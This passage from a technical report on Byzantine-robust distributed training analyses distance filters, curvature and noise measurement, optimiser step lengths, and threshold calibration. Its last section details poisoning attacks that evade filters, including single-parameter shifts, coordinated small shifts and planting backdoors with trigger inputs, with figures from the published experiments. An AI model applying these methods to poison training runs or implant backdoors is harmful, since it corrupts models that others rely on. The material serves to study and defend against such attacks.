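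Differences in data can push the machines' models apart in the same direction every round. If each machine averages with all the others and $\alpha=0.5$, an exchange roughly halves the distance between the models. The distance just before each exchange therefore settles at 1.6, with 0.8 left over from the previous round and 0.8 added since.

The radius shrinks to 1.6 at round 1,257, and machines that far apart then reject each other for the remaining 743 rounds. They can't recover because, without the exchange, the distance between them grows to 2.4 in the next round while the radius keeps shrinking. With $\kappa=3$, the rejections start at round 419. With $\kappa=0.5$, the radius ends at 1.8, so the machines never reject each other.

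If the learning rate then falls gradually to 0.0001, the distance between honest models shrinks to about 0.016, but the default radius stays at 1.1, about 69 times as large. Two attackers among ten accepted neighbours can then move the machine's model by $0.5\times0.2\times1.1=0.11$ per round, while its own training moves it by at most 0.004. Honest neighbours pull it back only if the attackers haven't pushed them in the same direction.

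A radius of $4\eta_tTG$ would suit both runs, because it scales with the learning rate. The radius is 1.6 throughout the first run and falls to 0.016 in the second. This formula is not from the BALANCE paper. It assumes clipped gradients and exchanges that halve the distance, so a sparser network would need a larger radius.

Fang and colleagues also found that the error rate rose when $\kappa$ was too large, which they attribute to machines rejecting honest neighbours. Shrinking the radius, as the default does, lowered the worst error rate under seven attacks only slightly, from 0.14 with a constant radius to 0.11. They argue that late attacks do less harm. When machines used a coordinate-wise median, the error rate was 0.55 after an attack in only the first half of training and 0.38 after one in only the second half. The late attack still did considerable damage, since the rate without an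 attack was 0.14.

### Rejecting or clipping when honest data differ

The table shows how far a neighbour with a weight of 0.1 can pull the receiver in one round under each of the two approaches, for a radius of 1.

| Distance of the neighbour's model | Rejecting | Clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.1 |

Rejection removes all influence from an attacker whose model is far from the machine's own, but it also excludes an honest neighbour with unusual data. Clipping keeps that neighbour's contribution but lets the attacker shift the machine's model slightly in every round.

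He and colleagues tested this trade-off without any attackers. They connected two groups of ten machines by a single link. One group had images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other had 5 to 9. Under UBAR, the first group's models reached only about 50% accuracy across all ten digits, because the machine at the link discarded the one model that carried information about the other digits. That model looked like an outlier. A trimmed mean and a geometric median, which minimizes the total distance to all inputs, failed the same way. Clipping did about as well as plain averaging. Adding a second link between the groups helped clipping but not the other rules.

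The experiments of Fang and colleagues support rejecting only models that fall outside a generous radius. They used 20 machines, four of them Byzantine. Each machine had ten neighbours and images of only three digits. The table gives the highest error rate among the honest machines. In the Trim attack, Byzantine machines send models designed to defeat a trimmed mean.

| Rule | No attack | Trim attack |
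|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Self-centred clipping | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| BALANCE | 0.10 | 0.14 |

UBAR's loss test probably contributes to its poor result without an attack, since a model trained on other digits tends to do badly on the receiver's images. The result for clipping may not apply to the method of He and colleagues, because Fang and colleagues describe it differently from the published rule. They describe shortening each received model until its length is at most that of the receiver's own model, whereas the published rule shortens the difference between the two models. Under the rule Fang and colleagues describe, an attacker could send the receiver's model with every sign reversed, and clipping would leave it unchanged because it has the same length as the receiver's model.

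No rule can find the correct average in every case. A proof by He and colleagues considers a group of machines that all hold the value 0 and have links to two other groups. One is honest, and the other is a single Byzantine machine pretending to be a whole group. The first group receives the value 0 from one neighbouring group and 1 from the other. If the honest neighbours hold 0, the correct average is 0, but if they hold 1, it is 0.5. The first group receives the same values in both cases, so any rule must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

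### Testing a summary before downloading the model

All three rules require a machine to download a neighbour's whole model before it can reject it. In *Screen Before You Fetch*, Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues (2025) avoid this with SketchGuard, which first compares short summaries of the models, called sketches. SketchGuard can be added to any filter that uses a distance threshold, and they mainly test it with BALANCE.

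A sketch assigns each parameter to one of $k$ buckets at random, gives it a random sign and sums each bucket. Suppose two models differ by $(3,-1,2,0)$, a squared distance of 14. With two buckets, the first two differences might share a bucket and add up to 4 or 2, depending on their signs, while the other bucket holds 2. The squared distance between the sketches is 20 or 8, with an average of 14. More buckets make the estimate more accurate.

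An attacker who knows the assignment can hide a change of any size. It only has to add 1,000 to one parameter and subtract 1,000 from another with the same bucket and sign. SketchGuard therefore works in this order:

1. Each machine sends its neighbours a cryptographic hash of its model, which prevents it from changing the model later.
2. The machines draw a new random assignment and exchange sketches.
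3. Each machine applies the distance test to the sketches and downloads only the models that pass.
4. It checks each downloaded model against the hash and the sketch, and repeats the distance test on the full model.
5. It permanently bans a neighbour whose model doesn't match its hash or sketch.

Because of the repeated test, compression can never let in a model that the original filter would reject. It can still cause an unnecessary download or the loss of an honest neighbour. If the sketches estimate squared distances and lengths to within a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$, such mistakes happen only when the true distance is between

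$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}}\quad\text{and}\quad\sqrt{\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

times the radius. For $\varepsilon=0.15$, this is 0.86 to 1.16 times the radius. Rangwala and colleagues used 400 numbers to summarize models with about 830,000 to 1.07 million parameters. In theory, the relative error of the squared distance then has a standard deviation of 7%, and they measured 9%.

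SketchGuard reduces traffic only by avoiding downloads of the models it rejects. With 30% Byzantine machines, it reduced traffic by 30% when BALANCE rejected their models, but did not reduce it when BALANCE accepted them. On simulated links of mixed speed, rounds took 26% less time than with BALANCE under attack, but 21% more when there was no attack, because of the extra exchanges. When well-connected machines passed on models for slower ones, rounds under attack took 39% less time than with BALANCE, and rounds with no attack were no longer slower.

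The error rate stayed within 0.003 of BALANCE's under the standard attacks. Rangwala and colleagues also placed poisoned models just inside and just outside the radius and trained image classifiers on handwritten characters. The table gives the error rates.

| Distance relative to the radius | BALANCE | Sketch test only | SketchGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.910 |
| 1.05 | 0.292 | 0.682 | 0.292 |
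| 1.20 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.292 |

Of the poisoned models at 1.05 times the radius, 17.6% passed the sketch test, and the second distance test rejected them. Using the median of five independent sketches lowered that share to 3.4%. Poisoned models at 0.80 times the radius passed every test and ruined training.

The radius in these experiments was very large. Rangwala and colleagues set $\gamma=2$ and call this BALANCE's published default, but Fang and colleagues used 0.3. With $\gamma=2$, a machine would initially accept its own model with every sign reversed. For the first 69% of training, it would accept an all-zero model. For poisoned models at 0.95 times the radius, reducing $\gamma$ to 1 cut BALANCE's error rate from 0.90 to 0.57, and reducing $\gamma$ to 0.5 cut it to 0.34.

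### Screening in a public training run

Exchanging whole models is impractical for the largest public runs. Each copy of a model with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 gigabytes, so a machine with ten neighbours would have to download 1.44 terabytes per round. In the Covenant run, peers uploaded only compressed changes.

The run's rough distance limit rescales uploads relative to their median length, so it resembles clipping with a radius set by the other peers. This radius shrinks automatically when the learning rate falls and honest peers move less, and it doesn't depend on the length of the model. But someone has to collect uploads from many peers, most of them honest, which isn't guaranteed for a machine with only a few neighbours.

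Rescaling also ignores direction. If 19 honest peers send the same change and one attacker sends its exact opposite, all 20 uploads have the same length, so rescaling changes none of them. An equal average then moves the model 90% as far as the honest peers intended. If half the uploads were reversed, the model wouldn't move at all. Protection against uploads that point the wrong way therefore has to come from the validator's choice of which uploads to include.

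## Measuring the constants in a real network

The bounds so far have used round numbers such as $l=1$, $s=0.5$ and gradients of length at most 2. Applying them to a real network and training recipe requires measuring the curvature of the loss, the gradient noise and the length of a step. Curvature is the hardest to measure because it changes during training and depends on the learning rate.

### Three ways to estimate the Lipschitz constant

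One can bound $l$ globally by working out how much each layer can stretch its input and multiplying the results. Take a chain of 20 layers with one weight each, an input of 1 and the loss $\frac12(w_1w_2\cdots w_{20}-y)^2$. The curvature in the direction of one weight is the square of the product of the other 19, which is 1 when every weight is 1 and $2^{38}$, or about 275 billion, when every weight is 2. No finite $l$ covers all possible weights. Limiting the weights gives a finite bound, but it is still enormous. In wide layers the product is also loose, because it assumes that each layer's output points in the direction the next layer stretches most.

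El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite work on layer-based bounds but give no value of $l$ for their own networks. They write that $l$ "can be arbitrarily high". That is fine for a convergence proof, which only requires that some $l$ exists, but a filter requires its actual value.

A local estimate is more useful. Near a given model, $l$ is the largest curvature in any direction, which is the largest eigenvalue (in absolute value) of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. With a million parameters this matrix has a trillion entries, but power iteration never writes it out. It only needs the product of the Hessian $H$ with a vector $v$, and two gradients on the same data give a good approximation:

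$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla L(\theta+\epsilon v)-\nabla L(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

We start with a random $v$ of length 1 and repeatedly replace it with $Hv$, rescaled to length 1. Suppose the curvature is 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and $v$ starts with equal parts of both. After one round the parts are in the ratio 4 to 1, and after two rounds 16 to 1. The estimate of the largest curvature, $v\cdot Hv$, goes from 2.5 to 3.82 to 3.99.

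Each product must use the same data throughout, but an estimate based on a single mini-batch tends to make the top eigenvalue too high. Suppose one mini-batch has curvatures of 4 and 0 in two directions, and another has 0 and 4. Each has a top eigenvalue of 4, but the top eigenvalue of their average is 2. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mini-batch also makes the lowest eigenvalue look too low, and corrects for this with a stochastic version of power iteration. A simpler remedy is to average each product over many mini-batches. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used 10 million tokens for a language model with 150 million parameters, and found no significant difference with 100 million tokens.

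They wanted the whole spectrum, not just the top eigenvalue, so they used the related Lanczos method with 1,200 products per run. The stored vectors took up about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 graphics processors. Computing the top eigenvalue alone usually takes far fewer products and only a few stored vectors.

The third method computes Kardam's ratio of gradient change to model change along the training path, but with both gradients from the same mini-batch. It can underestimate $l$ because the path covers only some directions. In the example with curvatures of 4 and 1, a path along the flatter direction gives 1. For drift between replicas, it makes more sense to take two honest replicas from a trial run, compute both gradients on one mini-batch, and divide the difference between the gradients by the distance between the replicas. This measures curvature in the direction in which the replicas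 differ.

Local measurements stay valid only briefly, especially early in training. Meterez and colleagues replaced the loss with a fixed quadratic approximation at various checkpoints and continued training on it. The approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for at most 0.3% of the run when they started 10% of the way through training, and for at least 8.4% of the run when they started 90% of the way through.

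### Training near the edge of stability

On the running example's loss $2\theta^2$, where $l=4$, each step of gradient descent multiplies $\theta$ by $1-4\eta$. At $\eta=0.5$ this factor is $-1$, and the model jumps between 1 and $-1$ forever. At $\eta=0.6$ the factor is $-1.4$, and the jumps grow. In general, gradient descent on a quadratic loss with curvature $\lambda$ is stable only if $\lambda$ is at most $2/\eta$.

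In 2021, as Cai and colleagues recount, Cohen and colleagues found that full-batch training, which uses all the data at every step, typically reaches this limit even with a sensible learning rate. The top eigenvalue, also called the sharpness, rises to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there. The loss no longer falls at every step, but it keeps falling over longer periods. This regime is called the edge of stability.

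So $l$ depends on the learning rate as well as on the network and the data. Halving the learning rate may not halve $\eta l$, because $l$ may double in response. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), however, sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would settle and the effective learning rate lets it increase.

With small mini-batches, the top eigenvalue of the full loss settles below $2/\eta$, by a gap that depends on the batch size. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) offers an explanation for this gap. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different quantity, which they call batch sharpness, reaches $2/\eta$ whatever the batch size. Batch sharpness is the average curvature of a mini-batch's loss along that mini-batch's own gradient. Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers.

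Two groups have recently tested language models. Cai and colleagues examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs of models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint they built a quadratic approximation of the loss, cancelled its negative curvature and simulated training on it at various learning rates. In one typical case the simulation stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times. Many checkpoints were this close to the threshold for divergence. Training moved away from the threshold once the learning rate had decayed far enough, and small batches kept it away after the early phase.

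Meterez and colleagues disagree with Cai and colleagues about small batches. They varied the learning rate and the batch size around each checkpoint, and found that most of training was within a factor of two of the edge at batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024. At 1 and 64, mini-batch noise caused the instability, so making the batch smaller could also trigger it. They suggest that Cai and colleagues missed this because their simulations ran for at most 50 steps, which covers very few tokens when batches are small. That explanation seems plausible to me, but either way the evidence gives no reason to assume that $\eta l$ is tiny.

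For Adam, these results apply to the Hessian rescaled by Adam's divisor for each parameter, which changes the units. Momentum also changes the stability limit. With the averaging version of momentum and $\mu=0.9$, the limit on a quadratic is $38/\eta$ instead of $2/\eta$, so a measured eigenvalue well above $2/\eta$ isn't necessarily a mistake.

### What this does to the exchange interval

The published limit on the number of steps between exchanges is $T\le1/(3\eta l)$. At the edge of stability, $\eta l=2$, so the limit is one sixth of a step. Even servers that exchange models after every step would exceed it.

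The table shows the published limit for several values of $\eta l$, along with the corrected bound on drift after ten steps. As before, $\eta=0.001$ and $s=0.5$.

| $\eta l$ | $l$ | Published limit on $T$ | Corrected bound after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 333 | 0.015 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 16 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 3 | 0.064 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.17 | 71,000 |

With gradients clipped to length 2, the clipping limit after ten steps is 0.04 in every row. The corrected bound is tighter than this limit in the first two rows and looser in the others. At the edge, it is already looser after two steps.

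The interval of 333 steps in LiuBei and ByzSGD implies $\eta l=0.001$, a value that neither paper states or supports with a measurement. It would put the sharpness 2,000 times below the edge. This could be true at the start of training, and both algorithms compute $T$ once, before the first step. But sharpness often rises afterwards, so an interval that satisfies the formula at step 0 may violate it soon after. Even if the learning rate decays to a hundredth of its value at the edge and the curvature stays the same, the formula allows only 16 steps. The curvature may also grow, since Meterez and colleagues saw it start growing again as the rate decayed.

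ByzSGD nevertheless converged at $T=333$ under the attacks tested. That doesn't show that $\eta l$ was 0.001, because the formula predicts poorly when training fails. Every bound that uses only $l$ treats all curvature as pushing replicas apart. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, a gradient step multiplies the gap between two replicas by $1-\eta\lambda$. At the edge, where $\eta\lambda=2$, this factor is $-1$, so the gap reverses direction but stays the same size, whereas the bound without attackers multiplies it by $1+\eta l=3$.

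Negative curvature is the only kind that pushes replicas apart at every learning rate. Cai and colleagues found that, after warm-up, it was at most a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature. At the edge of stability, the gap would then grow by at most a factor of 1.2 per step, or about 6 over ten steps. This is far less than $3^{10}$, which is about 59,000, but over 100 steps the limit is still 83 million. The gap doesn't grow this much in real training, because the curvature changes as the model moves.

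Even the figure of one tenth isn't safe to reuse. Meterez and colleagues found that under Adam the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and significantly larger at 1,024. They suspect the cause is neurons that almost never activate, because their tiny gradients make Adam's divisor nearly zero. The two groups used different Adam settings, which may explain the discrepancy. Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, whether positive or negative, so interpreting the result requires checking the sign of $v\cdot Hv$.

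For a network near the edge, I would choose a short interval $T$ and measure the resulting drift, which is safer than deriving $T$ from $l$.

### Gradient noise

Noise is easier to measure, since the model can stay fixed. Compute two gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ at the same model from independent mini-batches. On average,

$$\tfrac12\|g_1-g_2\|^2=\sigma^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad g_1\cdot g_2=\|\nabla L\|^2$$

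where $\sigma^2$ is now the actual expected squared error of one gradient, not a ceiling on it. In the one-parameter example, each mini-batch gives a gradient of 6 or 2 with equal probability. Half the squared difference is 0 or 8, with an average of 4. The product is 36, 12, 12 or 4, with an average of 16. So $\sigma=2$ and the true gradient is 4, as it should be. A single pair is unreliable, so one should average over many. Simply squaring the length of one mini-batch gradient would give 20 on average, because it includes the noise.

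For the drift bound, $s$ is the largest distance between any two honest workers' errors, which can be computed directly from the same gradients. MDA's condition depends on $\sigma$ divided by the length of the true gradient. The LiuBei and ByzSGD papers call this the "variance to norm" ratio, although the condition uses the standard deviation. They measured it over the first 100 steps of training for batch sizes up to 256, and compared it with what two aggregation rules require.

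One of these rules was Multi-Krum, which scores each gradient by its distance from its nearest neighbours and averages the best-scoring gradients. Its condition failed at every batch size tested. MDA's condition held with one Byzantine worker at a batch size of 128 images, but not with five at 256. A figure caption by El Mhamdi and colleagues gives only 32 as the safe batch size for one attacker.

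The difference between the rules comes from their limits on the ratio. With 18 workers, five of them Byzantine, Multi-Krum needs a ratio below 0.08, while MDA needs one below 1.3. Noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so Multi-Krum would need a batch about 264 times as large as MDA's. Since 256 images weren't enough for MDA, Multi-Krum would need more than 67,000, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000. For MDA with 20 workers, raising the number of attackers from five to eight halves the allowed ratio from 1.5 to 0.75. Meeting the lower limit takes a batch four times as large, which means more than 1,024 images.

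MDA's condition is also probably easiest to meet in the first 100 steps, because later the true gradient shrinks while much of the noise remains. If $\sigma$ stays at 1.9 and the true gradient falls from 2 to 0.5, the ratio of noise to gradient rises from 0.95 to 3.8. Anyone who relies on the condition should repeat the measurement throughout training, especially near the end.

### Step length under Adam

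Under Adam, as noted earlier, the size of the gradient hardly affects the length of a step. AdamW, the version with weight decay that Cai and colleagues used, updates each parameter $w$ by

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{\nu}+\epsilon}-\eta\,\lambda_{\text{WD}}\,w$$

where $m$ is a running average of the gradient, $\nu$ is a running average of its square, $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero and $\lambda_{\text{WD}}$ sets the weight decay. If the gradient is steady, $m/\sqrt\nu$ is close to 1 or $-1$. Each of the $d$ parameters then moves by about $\eta$, and the whole step has length $\eta\sqrt d$. For 1.76 million parameters and $\eta=0.001$, that is 1.3.

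Noise shortens the step because gradients with changing signs cancel in $m$ but not in $\nu$. If the gradients are pure noise and $m$ keeps 90% of its old value at each step, the typical length is $0.23\,\eta\sqrt d$, or 0.30 here.

A guaranteed limit also exists. Let $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ be the shares of the old values that $m$ and $\nu$ keep. Writing both averages as sums over past gradients and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

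$$\frac{|m|}{\sqrt\nu}\le\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{(1-\beta_2)(1-\beta_1^2/\beta_2)}}\qquad\text{if }\beta_1^2<\beta_2$$

With $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.95$, the limit is 1.17, so no step, excluding weight decay, is longer than 1.54. With $\beta_2=0.999$, another common setting, the limit is 7.3 and a step can be up to 9.6 long.

These limits are too loose for most filters. With $\beta_2=0.95$, two replicas could be up to 31 apart after ten steps. If a typical weight is 0.02, the model's parameter vector has a norm of about 27, so a filter with this threshold could accept a model whose parameters are all zero. Clipping the gradients doesn't help, because Adam rescales them afterwards. A tighter guarantee requires clipping the finished update instead. When layers have different learning rates, as in the runs of Meterez and colleagues, $\eta\sqrt d$ becomes $\sqrt{\sum_k \eta_k^2 d_k}$, where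 the sum is over the layers.

A receiver that predicts the next model also needs up-to-date values of $m$ and $\nu$. Between occurrences of a rare word, the $\nu$ of its parameters decays towards zero. When the word returns, Adam adds the new gradient to $\nu$ before dividing, which keeps the step within the limit above. A receiver that uses an old $\nu$ divides by a number close to zero and predicts a huge step. Meterez and colleagues had this problem when they froze $\nu$ for their stability tests. They had to remove the 1% most extreme sequences because otherwise nearly every setting diverged after a single spike.

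### Optimisers that orthogonalise updates

Muon, a newer optimiser, updates each weight matrix as a whole. It keeps the directions of the momentum matrix but sets its nonzero singular values to about 1. These values measure how strongly the matrix stretches each direction. An update of rank $r$ then has length of about $\eta\sqrt r$. For a matrix of 1,024 by 4,096 with $\eta=0.001$, that is at most about 0.032, compared with 2.0 for a steady Adam step at the same rate. Many implementations also multiply the update by a factor that depends on the matrix's shape, so the actual length has to be calculated from the code. Developers usually leave some parameters, such as word embeddings, to Adam, and the squared length of the full update is then the sum of the squared lengths of the Muon and Adam parts.

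The length of a Muon step is thus almost known in advance, so it is easy to compute $2Tu$, the limit for steps no longer than $u$. But two honest updates can still point in different directions. Orthogonalising may even increase this difference, since it raises weak directions, which may be mostly noise, to the same strength as the others. Cai and colleagues leave for later work the question of whether Muon also trains at the edge of stability.

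### Calibrating on honest runs

Instead of deriving a threshold, we can measure how far apart honest models are. In a trial run on trusted machines, each receiver records the distance between its reference and every model it receives, along with the learning rate and the number of steps since the last exchange. A high quantile of these distances becomes the threshold. This method doesn't require $l$ or the noise level, and it works for any optimiser.

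Suppose the threshold is the largest of 999 distances recorded ten steps after an exchange. If the next distance from an honest model comes from the same distribution and all the distances are independent, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold. With 20 workers each testing one model per step, that means about one false rejection every 50 steps. But successive distances in one run tend to be similar, so 999 steps from a single run give much less information than 999 independent measurements. Several shorter runs with different random seeds would be better.

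The trial run needs simulated Byzantine workers that send different gradients to different servers. In a synchronous system such as LiuBei, honest servers drift apart only if a Byzantine worker makes them, so a run without one would record no drift between them, and the filter could later reject honest models.

Dividing each distance by the sum of the learning rates since the exchange makes the threshold easier to reuse. A distance of 0.02 after ten steps at a rate of 0.001 gives 2. If the rate falls to 0.0001, the threshold for ten steps becomes 0.002, while an unscaled threshold would stay at 0.02, ten times too loose. This scaling is only approximate, because the curvature responds to the rate. Cai and colleagues found that training left the edge of stability after an abrupt drop in the rate and sometimes returned later. One should therefore measure honest distances again right after any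 change in the schedule and after training has settled.

A threshold calibrated from a quantile of the distances in a trial run isn't guaranteed to hold under other conditions. Different data, larger batches, slower connections or an attack that the trial didn't include can all shift the distances. The clipping limit, by contrast, holds for every honest model that meets its assumptions, even under untested conditions.

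Warm-up needs its own calibration because the learning rate is rising and the curvature is changing quickly. The low negative curvature that Cai and colleagues report applies only after warm-up. If honest models suddenly spread out during warm-up, a threshold calibrated later in training will reject many of them. Batch sharpness can also spike later in training. Andreyev and Beneventano describe brief spikes that occur after runs of unusually sharp mini-batches make SGD overshoot.

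Such a spike would appear in the filter's log as a burst of rejections across many receivers and most senders, usually together with a jump in the loss. A single Byzantine server would instead cause repeated rejections of its own models while the other servers' models keep passing, unless it has already corrupted the receiver's reference. If models from more than $f$ servers fail at one receiver in the same step, the receiver should fall back on pulling from all the servers, as described earlier. Raising the threshold automatically would be risky, because a Byzantine worker that can provoke a spike could use it to raise the threshold enough for a poisoned model to pass.

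## Testing the filter against an attacker who stays inside the threshold

A well-calibrated distance filter accepts nearly all honest models, but it also accepts any poisoned model within the same distance. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay just below it at every step. The harm depends on where the attacker makes the change, how often they repeat it, and what they are trying to achieve.

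Most published attacks of this kind target gradients or workers' locally trained models. Their lessons also apply to a filter for received models, because a biased gradient produces a biased model.

### The whole distance in one parameter

Honest gradients usually differ a little in every coordinate. If the typical difference in one coordinate is $\delta$, two honest gradients with $d$ coordinates are about $\delta\sqrt d$ apart. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, point out that a Euclidean distance cannot distinguish this from one very large difference. Their attacker sends the average honest gradient plus an amount $\gamma$ in a single coordinate. The average is only about $\delta\sqrt{d/2}$ from each honest gradient, which leaves room for $\gamma$ to grow until

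$$\sqrt{\gamma^2+\tfrac12 d\,\delta^2}=\delta\sqrt d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma=\delta\sqrt{d/2}$$

For MDA, which the paper calls Brute, $\gamma$ is about 707 times the usual difference between two honest workers when the model has a million parameters and just under half the workers are Byzantine. If five of 11 workers send the same poisoned gradient, MDA can average all five with one honest gradient, which moves the result by five sixths of $\gamma$.

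An attacker has the same freedom to alter a received model. For the network with 1.76 million parameters and a typical weight of 0.02, LiuBei's threshold is at least 0.75 with eight Byzantine workers. A change of length 0.75 alters each weight by about 3% if it is spread evenly, but it is 37 times a typical weight if it falls on a single parameter. Even the clipping limit of 0.04 allows an attacker to triple one typical weight or reverse its sign.

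El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on image classifiers with nearly half the workers Byzantine. On handwritten digits, attacking only the first 50 updates ruined training under Krum, which picks the single gradient closest to its neighbours, and under a variant of the geometric median. Neither model recovered in the next 950 updates. MDA withstood this attack. On CIFAR-10, it preserved accuracy at an initial learning rate of 0.1 but failed at 0.5. The paper also states that a single Byzantine worker is enough to defeat such rules, but at least 23% of the workers in its experiments were Byzantine.

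Its remedy, Bulyan, adds a check in every coordinate. The server repeatedly applies a rule such as Krum to select $n-2f$ gradients. For each coordinate, it then averages the $n-4f$ selected values closest to their median. Every value it keeps lies between two honest ones, so no coordinate can carry a huge change. In the proof, the attacker's remaining leeway is on the order of $\sigma/\sqrt d$ per coordinate, but this assumes that noise is spread evenly, and an attacker has more room in a noisy coordinate.

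Bulyan needs $n \geq 4f+3$ workers to tolerate $f$ Byzantine ones. With nine of 39 workers Byzantine, it reached the same accuracy as averaging only the honest gradients. But it averaged just three values per coordinate, so it lost much of the noise reduction that many workers provide. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) presents a faster version, multi-Bulyan, and proves that it needs only $n/(n-f)$ times as many steps as averaging, which is 1.3 times as many in this setup.

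A machine that receives only one model can't take a median across models, but it can compare each parameter's difference with the spread of honest models in a trial run. It should also keep the Euclidean test, because if it limited only the largest difference, an attacker could shift every parameter by that limit and move the model a Euclidean distance $\sqrt d$ times as large.

### Small pushes that add up

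A deliberate bias in a constant direction accumulates faster than random errors, which partly cancel over time. Suppose honest errors have typical size $\sigma$, and an attacker shifts the combined gradient by $\varepsilon$ in the same direction at every step. After $t$ steps, the errors have moved the model by about $\eta\sigma\sqrt t$ and the bias by $\eta\varepsilon t$. A bias of $0.1\sigma$ is hard to notice in any one step, but after 100 steps its total effect exceeds that of the errors.

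Honest gradients pull the model back once it leaves the minimum. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, the displacement after $t$ steps is

$$x_t=\frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda}\left(1-(1-\eta\lambda)^t\right)$$

The model settles $\varepsilon/\lambda$ from the minimum, where the honest gradient cancels the bias. On the running example's loss $2\theta^2$, where $\lambda=4$, a bias of 0.4 holds the model 0.1 from the minimum and raises the loss by 0.02. In a flatter direction with $\lambda=0.01$, the same bias holds the model 40 from the minimum and raises the loss by 8. The learning rate affects how quickly the model gets there, but not where it ends up.

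The same thing happens when a machine measures distance from its own moving model. The decentralised radius given earlier is $4\eta TG$, for gradients clipped to length $G$ and rounds of $T$ steps. If Byzantine neighbours have a total weight $w$ in each average, they can push the machine's model by $4w\eta TG$ per round without exceeding this radius. Honest training moves it back by about $\eta T$ times the length of the true gradient, so the two cancel when that length is $4wG$. For $w=0.1$ and $G=2$, training can stall at a gradient of length 0.8, however small the learning rate. When $w$ is 0.25 or more, honest training can no longer overcome the attackers' push. These figures assume that the attackers push all honest machines the same way, so that honest neighbours offer no correction.

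### Attacks within the honest spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that uses this kind of bias and needs no access to honest workers' data. The corrupt workers first train honestly and use their own results to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each parameter across workers. They then all send the same model, with every parameter shifted $z$ standard deviations from its mean.

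A distance test has difficulty detecting this attack. Let $\sigma$ now be the typical distance of an honest model from the honest mean. Two honest models are about $1.41\sigma$ apart, while a poisoned model is about $\sigma\sqrt{1+z^2}$ from an honest one. These distances are equal at $z=1$, so a threshold that accepts typical honest models also accepts poisoned ones with $z$ up to 1.

Baruch and colleagues choose $z$ so that just enough honest values lie farther from the mean than the attackers' value to make that value the median. With 24 of 50 workers corrupt, this gives $z=1.75$. In their experiment on handwritten digits, with 12 of 51 workers corrupt, the formula gives only about 0.6 against a trimmed mean, but they used 1.5 and still reduced accuracy. The formula is therefore a poor guide to the largest shift worth testing.

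The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, where the network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The second column gives the relative loss of accuracy when 20% of workers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. The last two columns are for a backdoor that 24% of workers planted with shifts of at most 0.2 standard deviations.

| Rule | Accuracy lost | Backdoor success | Normal accuracy with backdoor |
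|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% | 51.9% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% | 52.5% |

Plain averaging did best because it diluted the attackers' shift across all the workers. The robust rules favour models that are close together, and the attackers' identical models form the tightest group. Averaging still fails if a single attacker submits an extreme model.

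A backdoored model behaves almost normally except on inputs with a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. On those inputs it gives the answer the attacker chose. With shifts of at most 0.2 standard deviations, the poisoned model is about $1.02\sigma$ from an honest one, closer than honest models are to each other. Lowering the threshold would therefore exclude honest models before the poisoned one. On handwritten digits, the backdoor worked on at least 99.9% of triggered images under all three robust rules, and normal accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. A loss test on trusted data would probably miss such a model too, unless the data included the trigger.

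The shifting attack also caused the drop from 67% to about 40% accuracy mentioned earlier, when eight of ByzSGD's 20 workers were Byzantine. El-Mhamdi and colleagues used the attack at its most damaging strength, and its effect was clear only when more than 20% of the workers were Byzantine. They attribute the drop to honest gradients that were noisier than MDA's condition allows, and larger mini-batches did make training more robust. This fits the published abstract of *A Little Is Enough*, which gives high variance between workers' gradients as a condition for the attack.

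*Fall of Empires* (2019) describes attacks that target the direction of the update. SGD makes progress when the combined gradient has a positive inner product with the true one. Limiting the distance between them doesn't guarantee a positive inner product once the true gradient is shorter than the limit. Suppose the true gradient is 0.2 and five honest workers compute $-0.9$, $-0.3$, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.3. If four attackers send $-0.2$, which is well inside the honest range, the median of the nine values is $-0.2$, and the model moves in the direction that increases the loss. The attack gets easier late in training, when the true gradient shrinks but the noise remains. The frozen and mirrored models from earlier exploit the same weakness in a model filter.

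### Defences that remember

A server that keeps records can catch a bias that it can't detect in a single step. Two cases with 20 workers show this. In the first, all workers are honest, and each sends 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the true gradient is 1. In the second, 18 honest workers always send 0 and two attackers always send 10, so the true gradient is 0. If the server receives two 10s and eighteen 0s in one step, it can't tell which case produced them, and any estimate it makes is off by at least 0.5 in one of the cases. Over many steps the difference is obvious, because in the second case the 10s always come from the same two workers.

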